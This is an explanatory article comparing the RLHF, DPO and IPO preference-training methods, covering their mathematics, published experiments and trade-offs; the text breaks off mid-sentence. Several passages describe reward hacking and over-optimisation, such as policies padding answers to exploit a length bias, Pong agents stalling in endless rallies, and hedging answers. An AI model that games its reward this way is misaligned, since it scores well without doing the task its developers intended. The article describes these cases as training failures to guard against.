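# RLHF, DPO and IPO compared: training data, reward hacking and output diversity

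## What the three methods share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) all train a language model on comparisons. A judge looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that judges pick. RLHF is the oldest of the three. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games and applied it to language models around 2019, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to pursue the same goal without reinforcement learning. Five months later, Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to correct a tendency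 to overfit that they had found in DPO.

It is often easier to say which of two summaries is better than to write a good one, so comparisons are easier to collect than expert examples. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) lists preference training as one of three stages in training a modern model, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that people recognise but struggle to specify, with a smaller gain in capability.

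### The model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, the model draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product over its tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on:

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

In reinforcement learning, a policy, written π, is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer, so the policy gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Because these probabilities always sum to one, training can make some answers more likely only by making others less likely.

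A model that has had only its initial training on internet text is a poor starting point, because it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant breeding and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

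Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the first part of that change. Developers collect example answers and train the model to give them higher probability, token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts, as the first step in building the InstructGPT models. Much later work followed the pattern those models set.

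Preference training then uses two copies of the fine-tuned model. One is the policy, which training changes. The other is the reference model, written π_ref, which stays frozen, and training discourages the policy from drifting too far from it. When the model that wrote a public dataset's answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use that instead.

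### The preference pair

All three methods learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w (w for "wins") and a dispreferred answer y_l (l for "loses"). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source training tool, illustrates the format with the prompt "The sky is", the preferred answer "blue" and the dispreferred answer "green". Users of the tool can train with either DPO or IPO on the same file of pairs by changing one setting.

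Real pairs are seldom so clear. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time, with a ranking of nine yielding 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which the researchers considered high for such a complex task. The labels also depend on the instructions. The contractors were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim only to have aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and themselves.

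Labels can come from paid annotators, from chatbot users choosing between two answers shown side by side, or from a second language model, which often follows a rubric written by people. *FocalPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of DPO, defines the labels as coming from human or AI annotators. Despite its name, RLHF can therefore use labels from an AI, and the mathematics of the three methods doesn't depend on who or what did the judging.

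### From comparisons to scores

A comparison gives only an order, and most training methods need a number. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

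The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 0.85 gives about 70%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. At 70% the odds are 7 to 3, and the logarithm of 7/3 is about 0.85.

Only the difference between answers' rewards matters, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward for a given prompt changes nothing. A reward of 3 can be judged only against the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

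RLHF and DPO, in their standard forms, rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a strong assumption that IPO does not make. If answer A scores 0.85 higher than B, and B scores 0.85 higher than C, then A must score 1.70 higher than C, so the model predicts that A beats C about 85% of the time. The model cannot fit a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three scores can satisfy all three preferences.

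### Distance from the reference model

The three methods need a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and they all take the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: draw an answer from the policy, ask how many times likelier that answer is under the policy than under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. In symbols:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_(y∼π) [ log ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

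Here E stands for the average, and y∼π means that the answers come from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they separate. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers and the reference model gives each of them half the time. A policy that splits 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.37, and a policy that always gives the same one of the two has a divergence of 0.69. If a policy instead always gives an answer to which the reference model assigned one chance in a million, the divergence is 13.8. Dropping ordinary answers therefore raises the divergence much less than adopting an answer that the reference model would almost never write.

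### The common goal, and what β does

With these pieces the shared goal fits on one line. The training looks for the policy that maximises

E_(y∼π) [ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

that is, the average reward of the policy's answers minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. The number β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. Azar and colleagues write τ for the same quantity.

Suppose again that the reference model splits evenly between two answers, and that one has a reward 0.85 higher, so that 70% of judges prefer it. The policy that maximises the goal gives the preferred answer with probability σ(0.85/β).

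- With β = 10 that is 52%, and the policy has hardly moved.
- With β = 1 it is 70%, the same as the share of judges.
- With β = 0.1 it is 99.98%, and the other answer has all but vanished.

A large β thus keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β lets even slight differences in reward move it far away. For DPO, an older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range. Even at β = 0.5, the top of that range, a response preferred 70% of the time makes up 85% of the output in the toy case.

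Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer. Much of the debate about these methods is over how well the penalty does either in practice.

The meaning of "reward" in the formula varies slightly between the methods. In RLHF and DPO it is the Bradley–Terry score, which has no upper limit. In IPO it is the probability that the answer beats another answer drawn from the source of the training data, so it cannot exceed one. Azar and colleagues show that both are special cases of one general objective and differ only in how they transform the preference probability before training maximises it.

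### Three routes to the goal

RLHF trains a separate reward model, then uses it to train the policy. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the reward model to predict those rankings. The policy then answered about 31,000 unlabelled prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the policy using the scores. DPO and IPO train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) rewrites the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, while IPO (Azar and colleagues) steers the gap between the two answers towards a fixed target.

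| | RLHF with PPO | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training produces | A reward model, then the policy | The policy | The policy |
| Answers in the training | Labelled pairs for the reward model; for the policy, fresh answers that it writes as training goes on | A fixed set of labelled pairs | A fixed set of labelled pairs |
| Source of the signal | The reward model's score, minus the KL penalty | The labels, through a logistic loss | The labels, through a squared loss with a fixed target |
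| Models in memory while the policy trains | Four: policy, reference model, reward model, critic | Two: policy, reference model | Two: policy, reference model |

The critic in the last row is a network that estimates how much reward an answer will earn, which PPO needs to judge whether the answer did better or worse than expected. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) counts these four models as the minimum for PPO, with the policy and the critic in training and the other two frozen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same count. Besides memory, PPO takes time, because the policy must write new answers throughout training, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes is usually slow. DPO and IPO can train without keeping their second model, the reference model, in memory, because Hugging Face includes an option to compute its probabilities in advance.

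The table shows each method as its inventors presented it, but the choice between offline and online training is less fixed than the other rows. Offline training uses a set of answers collected beforehand. Online training uses answers that a model writes, and a judge or reward model scores, during training. Answers from the current policy itself are called on-policy data. RLHF is normally online and DPO normally offline, but this is only a convention. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, list several online versions of DPO. Comparing ordinary RLHF with ordinary DPO therefore changes both the loss and the data, and either could cause a difference in the results.

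### Where the methods part

Four terms describe what can go wrong or be lost in training. Over-optimisation is further training that raises the measured reward, or lowers the loss, while the true quality of the answers falls. Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward, as when a reward model overrates long answers and the policy learns to pad its answers. Output diversity is how much a model's answers vary, across repeated samples for one prompt or across different prompts. Predictability is how well an observer can foresee a model's answers, including whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

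Rafailov and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the equivalence needs further conditions. Even when it holds, it applies to the end point of ideal training, while real training has limited data and stops early.

Azar and colleagues trace the differences between the methods to two approximations. The first is replacing comparisons with scores, and the second is assuming that a reward model trained on a fixed set of answers will also score new answers correctly. RLHF relies on both, DPO only on the first, and IPO on neither. But fewer approximations do not necessarily produce better models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a reward model restrains the policy because its scores are bounded,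 and that DPO gives up this restraint.

It is an open question whether the reward model in RLHF is mainly a source of error or a safeguard, and whether any advantage of RLHF comes from that model or from the fresh answers it scores. DPO and IPO avoid a separate reward model, but they can still over-optimise on the preference pairs. It matters how soon they do so and which answers gain probability when a dispreferred answer loses it. All three methods train the policy to favour what judges favour, so each may narrow the range of what the model writes. The size of this effect could depend on the loss, on β or on the data.

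## The case for RLHF: a separate reward model and fresh samples

RLHF's separate reward model began as a way to save human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach simulated robots and Atari players behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula, such as a good backflip. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. So they showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips, trained a network to predict which clip a person would pick, and used its predictions as the reward for everything the agent did. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour to collect.

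Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from length, because the models trained on feedback had learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points.

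With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended RLHF from one task to almost anything that OpenAI's customers typed into a test page. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. GPT-3 is a weak baseline, though, because it wasn't trained to follow instructions. When the comparison was a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning alone, labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at similar rates.

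These results are good evidence that preference training adds something to imitation, but weaker evidence about how best to spend a labelling budget. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford the obvious control, spending the same amount on high-quality example summaries. Neither team could compare RLHF with DPO or IPO, which did not yet exist.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model starts as a language model, usually one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Its last layer normally produces a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with one that produces a single number, then train the network on preference pairs to minimise

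loss(r) = −E [ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred answer wins, so the loss is small when the model gives high probability to the choices people made. If the model scores the preferred answer 0.85 above the other, that probability is 70% and the loss is 0.36. If it scores the preferred answer 0.85 below, the probability is 30% and the loss is 1.20. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's in both cases, but pushes more than twice as hard in the second.

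InstructGPT's rankings give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties that the researchers dropped. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one training step prevented this and saved computation, since the model processed each answer only once. Even then, more than one pass quickly made the model worse at predicting new rankings.

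To test how well such a reward model predicts the choices of labellers it was not trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a reward model of this kind predicts a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller would.

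### From one score to a signal for every token

Reinforcement learning then repeats the cycle of writing, scoring and adjusting, one batch of prompts at a time. The reward for an answer includes the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

This is the objective that all three methods share, written for a single answer. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and the penalty splits into one term per token. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.05, the penalty for that token lowers the reward by 0.02 × log 10, or about 0.05. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, that token's term raises the reward slightly.

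The KL penalty applies to each token, but the reward model scores only the finished answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens. PPO therefore uses a critic to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. The critic takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when the policy adds a token, that token's advantage, written A, is 0.3 minus its share of the KL penalty. Because the critic's predictions are rough, PPO usually blends in the changes that follow over the next tokens. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

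Stiennon and colleagues started the critic from the reward model's weights and kept it separate from the policy. In a shared network, early updates to the critic would have damaged what the policy had learned in pretraining.

### The clipped update

Writing answers is slow, so PPO takes several update steps on each batch. InstructGPT's batches held 512 answers, which the researchers split into eight groups, with one step for each group. By the eighth step, the policy differs from the one that wrote the answers, and the advantages have started to go out of date. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deal with this by limiting what any one batch can achieve. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

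min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, the value that Schulman and colleagues suggest and InstructGPT used, take a token that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rewarding decreases below 0.08. Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided. When an earlier step has moved a good token the wrong way, say down to 0.05, the clip does not apply and the full correction goes through.

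Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on the updates, the average was −0.39, though it was negative only because of one task. Replacing the clip with a KL penalty gave an average of 0.74 at best. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as an approximation to a trust region, a bound on the size of each update that earlier algorithms needed more computation to enforce.

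RLHF thus restrains the policy in two ways. The clip limits how far the policy moves from its recent version on one batch, but many small steps can add up to a large one. Only the KL penalty limits the total distance, because it always compares the policy with the frozen reference model.

### Cost, tuning and the removal of the critic

RLHF with PPO is expensive. Reinforcement learning on Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s is a thousand trillion operations a second), about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning. But pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the stage added less than 2% to the compute already used. A company that has already paid for pretraining can easily justify the extra compute, but it is a much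 bigger obstacle for a university group that starts from a free model. Human labels also cost money, although DPO and IPO need them too.

PPO also has many settings to tune: ε, β, the batch size, the number of steps per batch, and learning rates for both the policy and the critic. InstructGPT added another, the weight given to ordinary pretraining text mixed into the updates. PPO alone made the model worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and mixing in this text repaired most of the damage. Raising β instead, to hold the policy closer to the reference model, cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

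Much of this burden comes from PPO, and RLHF can run without it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* still describes RLHF as the dominant approach to alignment, but several newer versions have dropped PPO's critic. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that PPO is needlessly complicated for a policy that starts from a pretrained language model. The paper returns to REINFORCE, an older algorithm, and treats the whole answer as one action instead of assigning credit to individual tokens. Training raises or lowers the answer's probability according to how far its reward is above or below a baseline. In the paper's experiments, REINFORCE beat PPO by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate on every combination of dataset and base model. Gaps that wide may partly reflect how well the PPO runs were tuned, but they are still evidence that RLHF doesn't depend on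 the critic.

REINFORCE alone gives noisy updates. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) steadies them by sampling k answers to the same prompt and using the others as each answer's baseline. *Aligning to What?* (2025) writes out the resulting advantage of answer i:

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other answers' rewards) / (k − 1)

If four answers earn 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best has an advantage of 2 − 0.67 = 1.33, the two middle ones have 0, and the worst has −1.33. Each answer's baseline excludes its own reward, and the estimate is unbiased, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out. *Back to Basics* also finds RLOO fairly robust to noise in the reward and to the choice of β, which is directly relevant to the complaint about tuning.

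Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clip but, like RLOO, takes its baseline from a group of answers. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by ten would therefore leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, while RLOO's would grow tenfold. GRPO also removes the critic, which is typically as large as the policy according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so the four models in memory counted in the previous section become three. As Lambert notes, GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than the reward. It needs far more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

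With a group baseline, when every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) addresses this problem in mathematical proofs, where a program marks each attempt right or wrong, by accumulating samples with non-zero advantages until they fill a batch. A reward model gives finely graded scores that are seldom exactly equal, so the problem matters less in RLHF.

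### A judge for answers that nobody has labelled

The argument for RLHF is that a trained reward model can score as many new answers as the developers can generate, even on prompts that no labeller has seen. This holds whichever algorithm makes the updates. InstructGPT was trained on about 256,000 such answers, roughly eight for each unlabelled prompt, with no further labelling.

That number is less impressive given that the contractors had already ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 answers to train the reward model. It matters more that the policy itself generated the 256,000 answers, at every stage of its training. People ranking by hand could hardly have kept up with a policy that changed after every batch.

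This works only if the reward model's scores remain accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues found that they did to some extent. Their larger reward model, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, matched people's choices between summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. On a harder comparison, between two summaries from models already trained on feedback, the reward model picked the one people preferred 62% of the time, while ROUGE, a standard measure based on word overlap, did no better than chance.

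Scoring the policy's own answers also lets training correct the policy's own mistakes. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to continue good text written by someone else. In use, it must continue its own text, including any errors, which it has had no practice recovering from. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* discusses this mismatch, called exposure bias, in connection with mathematics and programming, where one wrong step can ruin the steps that follow. If an RLHF policy develops a bad habit halfway through training, answers with that habit appear in the next batch and can receive low scores. A fixed set of pairs may contain no example of the habit. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* says that RLHF models outperform models with fine-tuning alone partly because RLHF searches for good answers beyond the examples.

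But training corrects a habit only if the reward model gives it a low score. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had asked labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. The labellers may have come to favour answers that hedge, which would have trained the reward model to score such answers highly. Fresh samples don't fix this kind of error, because the reward model rewards it each time it appears.

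Errors on unfamiliar answers are a more serious threat, because training constantly pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies, because the reward model had captured only part of the game. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns. Stiennon and colleagues also found that optimising too hard against an early reward model made summaries worse.

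The KL penalty is one defence, and new comparisons on the current policy's answers are another. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining on everything collected so far. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same cycle, though most of their comparisons came from supervised fine-tuned models and only some from PPO policies. The strongest version of the case for RLHF therefore requires fresh samples and also fresh labels, which people have to supply.

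### A scorer that developers can test and replace

Because the reward model is a separate network, developers can test it before using it to train a policy. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. The larger model did so 82.8% of the time, while a second group of people preferred the edited versions 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. The tests also exposed a bias towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Developers who know about such a bias can collect comparisons that counter it, or correct for length when they judge the results.

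Developers can also reuse one reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of all three sizes. They had found that 175-billion-parameter reward models trained less stably, and that the smaller one produced equally strong policies in early experiments. They also used its scores to choose among versions of the supervised model, because the scores predicted human preferences better than the usual measure, loss on held-out data.

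RLHF can also combine several reward models. Christiano and colleagues trained each one on a different sample of the comparisons, put their scores on a common scale and took the average. Where the models disagreed, the reward was uncertain, so the researchers had people judge those cases first. On some tasks, this worked less well than choosing comparisons at random.

If a reward model turns out to be faulty, developers can retrain it on better comparisons and reuse the same prompts and starting policy. They still have to run reinforcement learning again, but the retrained reward model can score every answer the policy generates in that run, including answers to prompts outside those comparisons.

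## The case for DPO: training directly on preference pairs

DPO combines RLHF's two steps, training a reward model and then training the policy against it, into one. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the objective the methods share, every reward function has exactly one best policy, and that a short formula connecting the two can be used to work backwards from a policy to its reward. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, adjusting it until the reward it implies matches the labels.

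### The best policy for a given reward

For any reward r, the policy that maximises the shared goal, average reward minus the KL penalty, is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each answer's probability under the reference model is multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by the normalising term Z(x), which is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to one.

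To see why this policy is the best, rewrite the goal for one prompt in terms of π*:

E_(y∼π) [ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* maximizes the objective.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%, but 70% of judges prefer A, so A's reward is 0.85 higher. If B's reward is zero and β is 1, A's share of 0.2 grows by a factor of exp(0.85), or 2.34, to 0.47, and B's stays at 0.8. Dividing both by their sum, Z = 1.27, gives A 37% and B 63%. B still leads because the reference model favoured it so heavily.

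Other researchers had derived this formula before DPO. It is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 answers of 100 tokens.

### From the policy back to the reward

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

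In the example, the first term is 0.61 for A and −0.24 for B. Adding log Z, which is 0.24, recovers the original rewards of 0.85 and 0.

Z is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to both answers. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference Z cancels: 0.61 minus −0.24 is 0.85, with no need to know Z at all. What remains is the implicit reward, β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer over the reference model's. Putting it into the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model gives the DPO loss:

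loss(π) = −E [ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward in this form is as flexible as a free-standing score, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. Any reward function then has exactly one counterpart in the implicit form, which differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect the predicted preferences or the best policy. They also cancel when the data are rankings of several answers, like those that OpenAI's contractors produced for InstructGPT.

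### What each update does

For each pair, training moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β × σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) )

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, and ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. The last bracket raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the dispreferred answer's. The middle factor scales this update and equals the probability, under the policy's implicit rewards, that the dispreferred answer wins.

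At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If training on other pairs leaves the dispreferred answer's implicit reward 2 higher than the preferred answer's, the weight rises to 0.88. Once the preferred answer is 2 ahead, the weight falls to 0.12, and at 5 ahead it is below 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

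With β at 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 2 means that the odds of the preferred answer over the dispreferred one have grown by a factor of about 485 million. The factor is this large because it applies to whole answers, where small changes in token probabilities multiply. If both answers are 100 tokens long, making each token of the preferred answer about 10% more likely and each token of the dispreferred answer about 10% less likely is enough to produce it.

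The weight DPO gives a preference pair depends on how far the probabilities of its two answers have moved from the reference model's, so the policy may still be more likely to write the dispreferred answer after the weight has become small. The loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the dispreferred answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

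### One supervised stage

The practical argument for DPO is that its loss is simple to compute. The policy and the reference model each compute log-probabilities for two answers, the loss compares the four values, and gradient descent updates the policy. DPO needs no sampling, reward model or critic. Rafailov and colleagues used the same settings in almost all their experiments: a β of 0.1, 64 pairs per step and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They raised β to 0.5 for summarization.

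Supporters of DPO also have a theoretical explanation for why PPO is unstable. The normalising term that DPO cancels has a counterpart in RLHF, which acts as a baseline for the reward on each prompt. Leaving out this baseline doesn't change the best policy, but it makes the updates noisy. PPO's critic supplies the baseline but can be difficult to train. The argument is weaker against RLOO and GRPO, which don't use a critic.

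Errors in RLHF can also pass from one stage to the next. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, points out that a reward model is hard to train well, that a poor one can badly affect the policy, and that RLHF also uses the reward model to train the critic. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives simpler code and steadier training as DPO's main advantages. Neither advantage depends on DPO producing better answers, so a team without the resources to keep a PPO run stable might reasonably choose DPO even if a perfectly tuned PPO run would do slightly better.

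Several developers who publish their training recipes have chosen DPO. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used it in place of PPO for the preference stage of Tülu 3 in the same year and of Olmo 3 in late 2025. In both models, this stage came after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

### The original experiments

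Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 large, fine-tuned on film reviews, had to continue the first few words of a review in a positive tone. The researchers scored the results with an existing sentiment classifier so that they would know the true reward. The fine-tuned model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the researchers used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all.

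The researchers measured the true reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps across 22 training runs with different methods and settings. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that received the classifier's score directly instead of a learned reward model's. This last result is odd because that version of PPO was trained to maximise the same reward that the experiment measured. PPO probably optimised it badly. That supports the claim that DPO is easier to get right, but it doesn't show that a separate reward model does any harm.

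The second task used the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, where the choice of tokens is more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J before fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less.

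In a test based on 272 responses, human judges preferred DPO 58% of the time when it was sampled at a temperature of 0.25 and PPO at zero. GPT-4 preferred DPO in the same comparison 54% of the time when told to value concision and 47% when not. People agreed with one another only 65% of the time on this comparison, so the two methods were probably close.

The researchers then gave both policies news articles, which neither had trained on. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. The PPO policy had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, which its reward model made possible. The extra posts brought no visible benefit in this test, but it compared only one pair of policies.

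In the third task, Pythia-2.8B learned from 170,000 dialogues published by Anthropic, each ending in two answers and a human choice between them. GPT-4 judged the results, and DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers improved on the preferred ones in the dataset. It matched or beat a method that needs much more computation, which samples 128 answers to each question and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The comparison lacked a proper PPO run. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same data, found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, and used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO.

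### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

The claim that DPO and RLHF share an optimum depends on conditions that real training only partly meets. One is that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because otherwise there is no true reward for either method to recover. The sentiment task did not meet this condition, since the classifier always picked the more positive text, while the Bradley–Terry model assumes that judges sometimes disagree. If one answer is always preferred, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, a weakness IPO was designed to fix.

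The policy must also be able to represent the optimum, π*. The formula for π* assumes training can set the probability of every answer freely, but a real network shares its parameters across all prompts and answers.

The data must also cover enough of the possible answers. The derivation assumes unlimited pairs sampled from the reference model. In practice, the loss constrains only answers that appear in the data, and only relative to the answers they were compared with. If judges compare A with B and C with D, but never compare answers across the two pairs, the labels determine how A and B share their probability and how C and D share theirs, but not how much each pair gets. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* therefore requires a chain of comparisons linking the answers to each prompt before it extends its results from pairs to the whole policy. Anthropic's dialogues have one pair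 per prompt, so the labels leave every other answer to that prompt unconstrained, and what happens to those answers depends on how the network generalises. RLHF has a coverage problem too, since its reward model learns from the same pairs, but its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates.

### A disputed condition on the reference model

The main theorem of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, published in 2026, adds a requirement. It holds that the two methods pursue the same objective if and only if, for every pair in the data,

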